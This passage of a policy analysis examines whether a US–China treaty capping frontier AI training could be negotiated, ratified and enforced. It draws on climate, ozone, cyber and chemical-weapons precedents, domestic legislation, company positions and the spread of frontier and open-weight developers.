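| Paris Agreement, Article 2(2) | 12 December 2015 | "will be implemented to reflect equity and" it | "in the light of different national circumstances" |

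"Equity" was the main addition. Third World Network reported that a group of developing countries, including China, had pressed for it in Lima. China had therefore agreed on wording with the United States, then kept bargaining alongside its allies for better wording.

The two presidents also borrowed the UN talks' call for "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force", a formula the conference had adopted in 2011. They were writing for a negotiation that already had a secretariat, a deadline and nearly 200 participants, none of which exists for a frontier AI treaty.

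A 2016 White House summary, *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes*, called the two countries' leadership "a major contributor" to the Paris Agreement. But the White House was judging its own work, and nobody can know how the talks would have gone without the US–China announcement. The wording of the announcement and the agreement is better evidence, because anyone can compare the two texts.

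### What Paris requires

The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but its binding duties on emissions are mostly procedural. Each party "shall" prepare a national plan, submit a new one every five years, provide the information needed to understand it, and account for its emissions. It must also pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting the plan. Rajamani, in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, calls these "binding obligations of conduct", rather than duties to achieve a result.

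A country could promise to cut its emissions by 30%, pass a carbon tax, report honestly and manage only 10% without breaching the Paris Agreement. It would be in breach if it refused to submit another plan, even if it had met its target.

The targets are in the national plans, which the secretariat keeps in a public registry outside the treaty. Article 4 says that developed countries "should" adopt targets covering their whole economies. The final draft said "shall", but the United States objected in the closing hours, partly because a binding target might have needed the Senate's consent. A committee helps countries comply, but it must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

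The targets in the 2014 announcement were of the same kind. The United States "intends" to cut emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China "intends" its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030. Under the Paris Agreement, each party likewise submits a plan that it "intends to achieve". UN negotiators were already asking for "intended" contributions before the announcement, but the United States and China showed that they could both accept this approach.

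They also helped bring the treaty into force, which required ratification by 55 parties that together produced 55% of the world's emissions. The United States and China, which accounted for about 38% by the UN's count, both joined on 3 September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later. If both had stayed out, states producing nearly nine tenths of the remaining emissions would have had to join.

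An AI treaty could copy this rule using shares of computing power. Epoch AI puts the United States' share at 72% and China's at about 10%, so a 55% threshold would give the United States a veto but not China. To give both a veto, the drafters would have to set the threshold above 90% or name the two countries.

### Why Copenhagen went differently

The Copenhagen Accord of December 2009 was only a political commitment and asked for less than the Paris Agreement later did. It included a promise of $30 billion in climate finance for 2010–2012 and a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020, according to C2ES's *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties*. Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa were part of a wider group, but settled the last points among themselves on the final evening. The American delegation put the wider group at about 30 countries, while Khor, in *Copenhagen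 ends by only "noting" an Accord after much wrangling*, counted 26.

News of a deal reached the press before most delegations had seen the text. The Danish prime minister, who was presiding, opened the closing session at three in the morning and gave delegates an hour to read the accord and decide. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) records what followed:

- Tuvalu said that announcing a deal before the conference had seen it was disrespectful to small states. It also complained that the accord lacked a scientific basis, an international insurance scheme and any guarantee that the Kyoto Protocol would continue.
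- Bolivia, with Cuba's support, objected to the one-hour limit and to what it saw as an undemocratic process.
- Venezuela complained of a lack of respect for sovereign nations.
- Nicaragua wanted the conference to treat the accord as a proposal from the governments that had negotiated it.
- Sudan said that the accord's limit of 2°C of warming would devastate Africa, and called the promised finance "a bribe".

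Most negotiating groups supported the accord, including the European Union, the African Union and the poorest countries. Speaking for the alliance of small island states, Grenada defended the drafting, in which its prime minister had taken part, as "sincere and legitimate". Grenada did not name Tuvalu, another member of the alliance, among the participants.

The few objectors could block adoption of the accord because the conference worked by consensus. Papua New Guinea had proposed at the start that a two-thirds majority should be enough, but other governments had not agreed. After a night of talks, the conference decided to "take note" of the accord, neither adopting nor rejecting it. Governments could add their names to a list of supporters by confirming this in writing (UNFCCC, 2009).

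Much of the Copenhagen Accord's content survived. At Cancún a year later, the conference put the 2°C limit and the finance goal into formal decisions after ordinary negotiations among all the parties. The five leaders had produced terms that most countries could accept, but had left the others no time to work on them. An American and Chinese team that unveiled a finished AI treaty at a UN summit would take the same risk.

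### Refrigerants: a bilateral understanding and a binding treaty

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are gases that cool refrigerators and air conditioners. They replaced chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but they trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Several governments wanted to phase them down under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, while China and India resisted. Negotiators in Copenhagen were still arguing over whether even to encourage the phase-down.

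Obama and Xi agreed to work together to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) at Sunnylands, California, in June 2013, and again in St Petersburg that September. Neither agreement set dates or quantities for other countries. In September 2016, the White House announced that the two leaders had committed to reaching an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that year, with an early freeze on HFC use and more money for developing countries. The parties to the protocol adopted an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, six weeks later.

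The Kigali Amendment sets binding limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Developed countries had to start cutting their use in 2019 and must reach 85% below their baseline by 2036. China and most other developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045. India and some others have until 2028 to freeze theirs. From 2033, parties may not trade HFCs with states that have not joined.

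This is the closest parallel to a cap on AI training among the wider agreements that followed a US–China understanding. Micronesia and Mauritius had proposed an amendment in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico had proposed another soon afterwards, so the idea did not originate with the two presidents, nor did they write the text. In 2013, however, China stopped resisting. The negotiators could then build on a treaty that every state had joined and that had a working fund to help poorer countries pay, and industry was already developing substitutes.

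### Hacking for profit

In September 2015 Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of trade secrets with the intent of giving companies a commercial advantage. In November the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, affirmed at Antalya in Turkey that no country should do so, and repeated the wording about intent almost exactly. The bilateral wording had become a shared standard within two months, but it was still only a political commitment.

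The evidence on compliance is mixed. The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by groups it believed to be based in China had fallen sharply. But it dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. It thought Xi's military reforms and American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014, might also explain the fall. In 2017 American intelligence agencies said Chinese activity was still well below its level before the pledge.

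The improvement did not last. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and their clients, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. American officials said this broke the 2015 pledge, which China denied. Hacking did fall for a time, so Rostoum, the CEPA fellow who doubts that the pledge ever had any force, may go too far. But the pledge was only partly responsible for the decline.

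It was also very hard to check. Neither government had promised to stop ordinary espionage, so an investigator who traced stolen aircraft designs to a Chinese agency would still have to show that the thieves meant to help a company rather than the air force. A promise not to train AI for a forbidden purpose would be hard to check for the same reason. A limit on computation would be easier to check because it does not depend on motive.

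### Leaving Paris twice

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but no party could give notice of withdrawal until the treaty had been in force for it for three years. The United States gave notice on 4 November 2019, the first day it could, and left a year later, according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (United Nations, 2019). The waiting period kept the country in the treaty for more than three years after the announcement, but it did not keep the country committed to its target, which Trump had immediately said he would stop pursuing.

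President Biden rejoined in February 2021, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The new three-year period had already run out when Trump returned to office. He gave notice on 27 January 2025, and the second exit took effect exactly a year later, according to a UN notice, *United States of America* (2025).

He has since begun withdrawing the United States from the 1992 convention itself. A second notice, *United States of America* (2026), sets the exit date as 27 February 2027. Only parties to the convention may join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first.

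No country besides the United States has left, and 194 parties remain, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*. The treaty has survived the withdrawal of one of the two states that did most to launch it. But staying in demands little, since each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it, so the treaty's survival is less impressive than it sounds.

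A cap on frontier training would be much more vulnerable to a US departure than the Paris Agreement. The United States produced about 18% of the emissions in the count that brought Paris into force, but its share of AI computing power is about four times as large, so if it left, the cap would no longer cover most of the computing power it had restrained.

### When a bilateral text helped

Copenhagen failed even though its obligations were light, so light obligations alone do not make a great-power text acceptable to other governments. The five leaders had presented a finished document on the last night. By contrast, the 2014 announcement came thirteen months before Paris and left other governments to choose their own targets and to negotiate finance, reporting and compliance. The HFC understanding left the dates of the cuts open, so India was able to negotiate its extra four years.

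In both cases, a body open to every party to an existing treaty wrote the final text. The great-power-first sequence would give Washington and Beijing much more control, closer to what the American and Soviet co-chairmen had over the NPT. The NPT negotiations suggest such control can work if other governments have months to demand changes and the forum can adopt a text by majority vote. Under a consensus rule, half a dozen objecting governments might be enough to block the text.

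The bilateral texts achieved less on their own when they committed the two countries to more. Six words on national circumstances could move almost unchanged from a presidential announcement into a treaty, and a shared definition of a serious AI incident might do the same. The HFC limits needed an existing treaty, a fund, substitutes and three years of further negotiation, even though neither government thought HFCs would determine which country was more powerful.

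## Could each government bind itself and its AI companies?

Frontier models belong to firms, which raise the money, hire the researchers and choose when to start training. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* describes frontier AI as the first technology this important that governments neither developed nor incubated. In the 1960s, by contrast, governments owned the nuclear weapons. Companies such as Du Pont and Union Carbide ran some of the American factories, but the US government owned the plants and the bomb material and decided how many weapons to build.

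A treaty can cover frontier AI even though private companies own it, because governments already carry out treaties by regulating banks, airlines and drug makers. Private ownership does add steps, since after consenting to the treaty, a government must pass a law that applies to companies and give some agency the power and staff to enforce it. The law must then stay in force despite lobbying and changes of president.

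### Consent in Washington

Under the US Constitution, the president can make a treaty if two thirds of the senators present agree, which means 67 if all 100 vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, so a treaty that every Democrat supported would still need 11 Republicans. That is difficult but possible. The Senate rejected a ban on nuclear tests in 1999, with only 48 senators in favour, but approved the New START nuclear treaty with Russia by 71 votes to 26 in 2010.

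The president can also ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majority. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993 and an interim US–Soviet limit on missiles in 1972. This route suits frontier AI because Congress would have to pass a law binding the companies anyway and could approve the agreement in the same bill.

Some presidents have instead made executive agreements on their own authority, as Obama did with the Paris Agreement. Such an agreement binds the country under international law but gives the president no new power over companies. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that a president could not turn an international duty into domestic law by himself. A 1961 law also requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the United States limits its "armaments" in a militarily significant way, and senators could argue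 that frontier models count as armaments.

Leaving a treaty is much easier than joining one. The Constitution does not say who may end a treaty, and presidents have often done it alone. When senators challenged President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979. Trump left a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019 without a vote in Congress. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO unless two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress approves. Congress could put a similar limit in an AI law, though lawyers disagree about whether the Constitution allows such limits.

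If a president withdrew from the treaty, a statute limiting American companies would stay in force until Congress repealed it, unless Congress had written it to lapse. Beijing would therefore have good reason to insist on a statute, even if an executive agreement could bind the United States sooner.

### Consent in Beijing

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body of about 170 members, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. It also has the constitutional power to end a treaty. A 1990 law requires the committee's approval when, for example, a treaty conflicts with existing Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve lesser agreements itself.

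The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress normally meets every two months, and the Communist Party's leaders settle important decisions before it votes. So it could ratify an agreement within weeks of a decision by Xi. In 2016 the committee voted to ratify the Paris Agreement on the day China formally joined it.

Outsiders would find it harder to tell whether China was keeping its promise than whether the United States was. An American employee who knew of a hidden training run could go to a journalist or an opposition senator. A Chinese employee has far fewer safe ways to speak, so the United States would have to rely more on inspectors and its own intelligence.

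### One threshold, two legal systems

The four-page text imagined earlier would require notice before any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and access to the data centre for inspectors. If both countries ratified it, each government would have to turn these requirements into rules for companies.

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to the treaty | Two thirds of the Senate, or a majority in both houses | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress |
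| Rule for companies | New act of Congress | New regulation covering training as well as public services |
| Likely agency | Commerce Department | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries |
| Entry for inspectors | Company's consent or a court warrant | Government order, with new rules for foreign inspectors |
| Penalty | Congress would have to create one | Fines, or an order to suspend a service |

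The United States briefly had a reporting requirement like this. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

A bill now before Congress would supply part of a more durable rule. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act*, published by Trahan's office, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to BillTrack50, large developers would have to publish their risk management plans and undergo annual independent audits, and licensed outside organisations would also continuously assess the very largest developers.

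The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's work on a model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. This power would not be enough to carry out the treaty. If a company in Texas secretly began a training run of 2×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the United States could be in breach of the treaty even though the Secretary had no evidence of imminent catastrophe. The bill also defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A newcomer might therefore have no obligations under the bill until it started its first frontier training run, whereas the treaty would require notice beforehand.

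Congress would have to add a duty to give notice, a right of entry for foreign inspectors and a power to stop any run that broke the rule, even if the model looked harmless. It would also need a quick way to change the threshold. The office that would run the Act could do this, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Without that power, a treaty body's decision might have no effect on American companies. In 2006, a federal appeals court ruled that later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, were not law that American courts could enforce.

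A fine would have to be very large to deter a forbidden training run. At the speed Scher and his co-authors assume, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 28 million H100 chip-hours, which would cost about $56 million at an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour. California's largest fine for breaking its frontier AI law, $1 million per violation, would add less than 2% to that. If a company expected to earn $500 million from the run and saw a 50% chance of getting caught, only a fine above $1 billion would deter it. An order to stop the run and delete the model would be more effective, because the company would lose what it had hoped to gain.

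China could write its rule faster. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, already requires developers of foundation models to undergo a security assessment, the Asia Society reports. The State Council or the CAC could extend the rules to training without waiting for the legislature. Admitting American inspectors to a Chinese data centre would be a much bigger change, and the security ministries would want a say in it.

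Congress may take longer. The FRONTIER Act must start again when the new Congress meets in January, and Lau and colleagues note that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her latest changes. Trump could veto the bill, and Democrats hold at least 259 seats in the House, at most 31 short of the 290 needed to override him there if every member voted. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

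### Who could stop a training run?

Even after passing a law, each government would still have to decide who enforces it. The Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, meaning the officials who understand frontier models have little power over them, while those with power often cannot evaluate them.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department, has the most expertise in testing AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI voluntarily let it evaluate their models, but it cannot license models or block their release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing evaluations.

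Other agencies share responsibility for AI. The National Security Agency has far more influence and expertise in cyberattacks. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024. The Treasury leads the talks with China, although it has little experience with AI. In October Trump added a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). Chinese negotiators would not get a clear answer if they asked which American official could halt a training run.

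An American negotiator would have a similar problem in Beijing. The CAC controls registration, the industry ministry writes technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has growing influence over data centres. China's foreign ministry can represent the country in talks but cannot direct these bodies or the army. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutes and does no testing itself, though American officials might take it for CAISI's counterpart.

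The Asia Society thinks this lack of capacity may limit the talks more immediately than mistrust does. The argument is convincing for a treaty that depends on judging whether a model is dangerous. A compute threshold requires less expertise, because officials can count chips and measure electricity without understanding what a model can do, but someone must still have the authority to enter data centers and shut down the machines.

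### What companies must do already

China is more used to imposing mandatory rules on its AI companies than the United States is. Sheehan judges that these rules have not dramatically slowed innovation. But regulators designed the early rules mainly to control information online, so their experience of checking political content would be of limited use for a treaty on AI training.

The main federal arrangement in the United States is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to models before release, so that agencies can test whether they would be dangerous in cyberattacks. The test that determines which models are covered is classified. Leading companies met officials at the White House in August to clear up confusion about the rules, but the government has kept its rulebook private (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its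 AI rulebook private*).

Companies face more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. According to the Center for American Progress, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which kept them off the market for weeks. The Center calls the secret arrangement a de facto licensing system. The US government can evidently stop a company from releasing a model, but export controls would be poorly suited to stopping a training run inside the United States.

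In August Chinese state television said that if the United States wanted to discuss rules, it must first prove that those rules constrained its own companies equally. The broadcaster asked for public rules and third-party audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met this demand. That seems generous, because a secret rulebook proves very little to another government, and the audits the Center cites, under an Illinois law, do not begin until January 2028.

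On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies made voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (IANS) reports that the one-page accord creates no enforceable federal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

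The companies have since agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary promises can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. An American court might eventually hold a careless developer to that standard, but China could not rely on this in a treaty.

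The accord also leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which Epoch AI counts among the five companies that own over 70% of the world's leading AI chips. A treaty's inspectors would need to enter their data centres no matter who was training models there.

Washington seems to prefer this lighter approach with China as well. Before the September talks, it floated the idea of asking both countries' developers to "police themselves" against AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for American Progress. If the developers only made voluntary promises, neither government would have an obligation that the other could hold it to.

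State laws are stricter. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's law takes effect the same month, and its audits begin a year later. None of the three laws caps training or gives foreign inspectors access.

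Federal politicians may also override state AI laws. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but would cancel state AI laws (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from adding duties on audits and incident reports. Trahan's November revision would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In February the White House also intervened against a Utah bill with the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, calling it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

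### Inspectors in private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that a treaty can bind private companies in rival countries. It began partly with a June 1990 agreement between Presidents Bush and Gorbachev to stop making chemical weapons and cut each country's stocks to 5,000 tons. The two presidents meant their agreement to help negotiators in Geneva, who were already working on a worldwide ban.

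Other governments still changed the terms of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They objected to a US plan to keep 2% of its chemical weapons until every state able to make them had joined, and Bush dropped it in May 1991. Negotiators finished the text in September 1992. The US–Soviet agreement never entered into force, but the Convention did in April 1997, and 193 states have joined.

Article VII requires each party to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do what the treaty forbids states to do. Egypt had wanted a similar clause on private activity in the NPT, but the United States refused. Each party must also name a national authority to deal with the treaty's inspectors. A similar rule would be useful for the US and China because neither government has yet decided who is in charge of AI.

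The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, they made 241 visits a year to industrial sites, out of roughly 5,000 that were open to inspection. That is about one visit per site every twenty years, though they go more often to plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals. A party can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site it suspects, but by 2025 none had done so. The United States and China both already let foreign inspectors into private factories for routine inspections.

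American chemical companies helped make this possible. They advised the negotiators, let officials try out inspections at their plants, and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. They also had money at stake, because the Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with states outside it. The industry's trade association estimated that staying out could cost American companies $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

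Applying the treaty at home took longer. Congress passed the necessary law in October 1998, and inspectors first visited a private American plant in May 2000. The law lets a company insist on a warrant and lets the president refuse an inspection he thinks may threaten national security. It also bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country. If Congress wrote the same exceptions into an AI law, China would surely claim them too, and each side could keep inspectors out of the data centres that worried the other most.

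### Where AI is harder

AI inspectors would have far fewer sites to visit, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. Inspectors could stay permanently at those companies' data centres rather than visit every twenty years.

Protecting secrets would be harder. A chemical inspector can often confirm that a plant is not making a banned substance without learning its recipes, but an AI model's weights, or trained parameters, are the product itself. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Companies in each country would fear that an inspector might help a rival in the other country copy their models. Inspectors could reduce this risk by measuring electricity and network traffic instead of reading code, but they would then learn less about what the chips were doing.

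Speed is also a problem. Three years passed between the Senate's vote on the Convention and the first inspection of a private American plant. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher et al. give, a compute threshold would have to fall about 27-fold in that time. The Convention also gives governments five days' notice of inspections at many plants. A company with 10,000 H100s could do most of a 5×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run in those five days.

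The biggest difference is commercial. The chemical industry gave up almost nothing it wanted to sell, since nerve gas had no private market. A cap on frontier training would restrict the product AI companies have staked their future on. Their support for a treaty would therefore mean more than the chemical industry's did, but would be harder to get.

### What the companies want

OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to slow automated AI development, the Center for American Progress reports. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed the letter, which did not say how a slowdown would work. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out three steps in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier": outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the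 industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the first, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

Anthropic has said it wants a mechanism for coordinated pacing that is "lawful, verifiable, effective". "Lawful" probably refers to antitrust law, which can punish competitors for agreeing to hold back a product. A treaty backed by a statute would remove that risk and bind rivals that would not join voluntarily. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* adds that governments have classified intelligence and secure computing that no company can replicate, and that democratic processes should settle such choices.

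A slowdown might also suit these companies, because a cap that took effect while they were ahead would protect them from competitors. But a developer that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for outside evaluators in its own offices, and the employees who signed the letter would be slowing their own work. Their support at least makes it harder for opponents to argue that the industry could not operate under limits.

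Meta is more doubtful. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, even though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. Two months later Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people might lose control of superintelligence and wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to VOA. He asked researchers to leave the "default path", which falls well short of endorsing a treaty.

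Nvidia has the most direct commercial reason to resist a cap, because companies that could not train larger models might buy fewer chips. Its known lobbying has been about exports. Lau and colleagues report that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 chip, after months of pressure from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had unusually good access to the president. Trump telephoned him in September while Huang was on stage at a conference, according to NPR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal* (2026). When Huang resigned in November amid the alleged scandal, Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to take him back, and they did so within 11 days.

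Nvidia might not oppose every treaty. A Daily Sabah article mentions Jensen Huang's efforts to keep access to the Chinese market, and a deal that exchanged chips for limits on training could reopen that market. Nvidia has also begun to require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, and a treaty's register would need that sort of information.

The scandal may instead make such a deal harder. Members of both parties want to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues describe one proposal that would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. If it passed, a president would have to go back to Congress before offering Beijing those chips in return for inspections.

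Companies can delay or weaken American rules, but they do not always win. The technology industry lost in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In a November 2026 exit poll, more than half the voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice for Congress. A treaty that voters understood as a safety measure might win votes in Congress even if Nvidia and Meta lobbied against it.

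Chinese companies rarely oppose the government so openly, though they can still be slow to comply. According to the Asia Society, large technology firms reportedly resisted when officials began to inventory their data as part of a plan for a national data market. The firms had commercial reasons to protect that data, and they would have at least as much reason to keep details of a frontier training run from the government. They would have even more reason if American inspectors were going to see those details.

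## Would the agreement hold when others can build frontier models?

A US–China agreement that bound every American and Chinese company would still leave out developers elsewhere. Nuclear negotiators had a similar problem, but their list of outsiders was short and changed slowly. By the end of 1964 five states had tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Governments ran all five programmes. Only five more states are thought to have built nuclear weapons since, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal.

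France tested its first nuclear bomb 15 years after the United States. In AI the gap can be much shorter. The French company Mistral released its Large 2 model 16 months after GPT-4 came out, and by Epoch AI's rough estimates, the two models took about the same amount of computation to train.

### Who is at or near the frontier?

The answer depends on what counts as near the frontier. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, and in late May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159. Here, a company is *at* the frontier if its best model scored within five points of the leader, and *near* it if its best model at least matched OpenAI's o3, which had led a year earlier with 147.

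| Country | At the frontier, May 2026 | Near it, May 2026 | Added by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta | xAI | |
| China | | Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai | DeepSeek |
| France | | | Mistral |

The last column is a judgement because it is not based on scores from the index. Mistral previewed its Large 4 model on 6 October. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, the model trailed GPT-6 Astra and two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3, at writing software, but beat Kimi K3 at legal work. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* adds that Chinese open models lead it on another general index and that Mistral ran all the published tests itself. The Chinese models are probably less than a year behind the frontier, so Large 4 probably is too. Any list of frontier developers that includes Mistral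 must also include DeepSeek.

That makes at least ten companies in three countries at the end of October 2026. Fewer countries have frontier AI developers than had nuclear weapons in 1964, but the list could grow quickly. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, lists France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as countries with notable developers. By Stanford HAI's count, the South Korean company LG released four notable models in 2025, as many as DeepSeek.

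Counting by computation gives a different list. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, from twelve developers in four countries. The developers included Aramco, Saudi Arabia's oil company, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used about 6×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, although it scored higher than o3. A treaty threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would therefore have covered Aramco's model but missed Kimi K2.5, which was much closer to the frontier.

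### Developers and computing sites

A company may train its models outside the country where it has its headquarters. In May 2025, for example, a group including OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi. A government can regulate its own companies abroad, but inspectors can enter a site only if the host country lets them.

| Developer | Computing site | What Washington and Beijing could control |
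|---|---|---|
| American | United States | The company and the site |
| American | Abu Dhabi | The company, but not entry to the site |
| French | United States | The site |
| French | France | Neither, apart from future supplies of chips |

Counts of data centres are a poor guide to which host countries matter. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China, but warns that the counts do not reflect size or computing capacity. China ranks fourth, although it has far more AI computing power than Germany or Britain. A treaty would need a register of large sites, which the US and Chinese governments could compile reliably only for their own territory.

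### Open-weight releases

Countries without a frontier developer can still get capable models by downloading them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day since 1 January, it compared the strongest open model with earlier leading models to find the latest date on which the leader was not clearly better. It counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of resampled estimates. When the open model had to score higher outright, the lag was six months.

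Both figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers cannot prepare for, and that leading companies keep some of their best models unreleased. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest, so a four-month lag would become nearly eight months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

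Whether the lag is four months or eight matters little for a treaty meant to last many years. Models that trail the frontier can also do serious damage. In the same month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

Mistral published the weights of Large 4 on 29 October. Its vice-president Pierre Stock told Journal du Net that cutting off access to a model is much harder once copies of its weights have spread online. He meant this as an advantage for customers, but a treaty body would see it as a problem. Mistral planned compressed versions that run on as few as four of Nvidia's B200 chips. Each B200 equals about 2.5 H100s, so four equal about ten H100s. That is below the 16-chip limit at which Scher and his co-authors would make governments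 register a cluster.

The United States and China could cut off much of the supply of new open-weight models by forbidding their companies to publish the weights of models above a certain size, because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. The French company Mistral would then become the main supplier, but copying its model would not give another country the chips, data and researchers needed to build the next one.

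### Falling training costs

If a model took *C* FLOP to train and better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor of *r* each year, matching the model after *t* years takes *C*/*r*<sup>*t*</sup> FLOP. Scher and his co-authors estimate that *r* is about three. The table applies that rate and a faster, illustrative rate of six to a model trained with 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

| Years later | FLOP if *r* is 3 | Chip rental | FLOP if *r* is 6 | Chip rental |
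|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5×10<sup>26</sup> | $280 million | 5×10<sup>26</sup> | $280 million |
| 1 | 1.7×10<sup>26</sup> | $93 million | 8.3×10<sup>25</sup> | $47 million |
| 3 | 1.9×10<sup>25</sup> | $10 million | 2.3×10<sup>24</sup> | $1.3 million |
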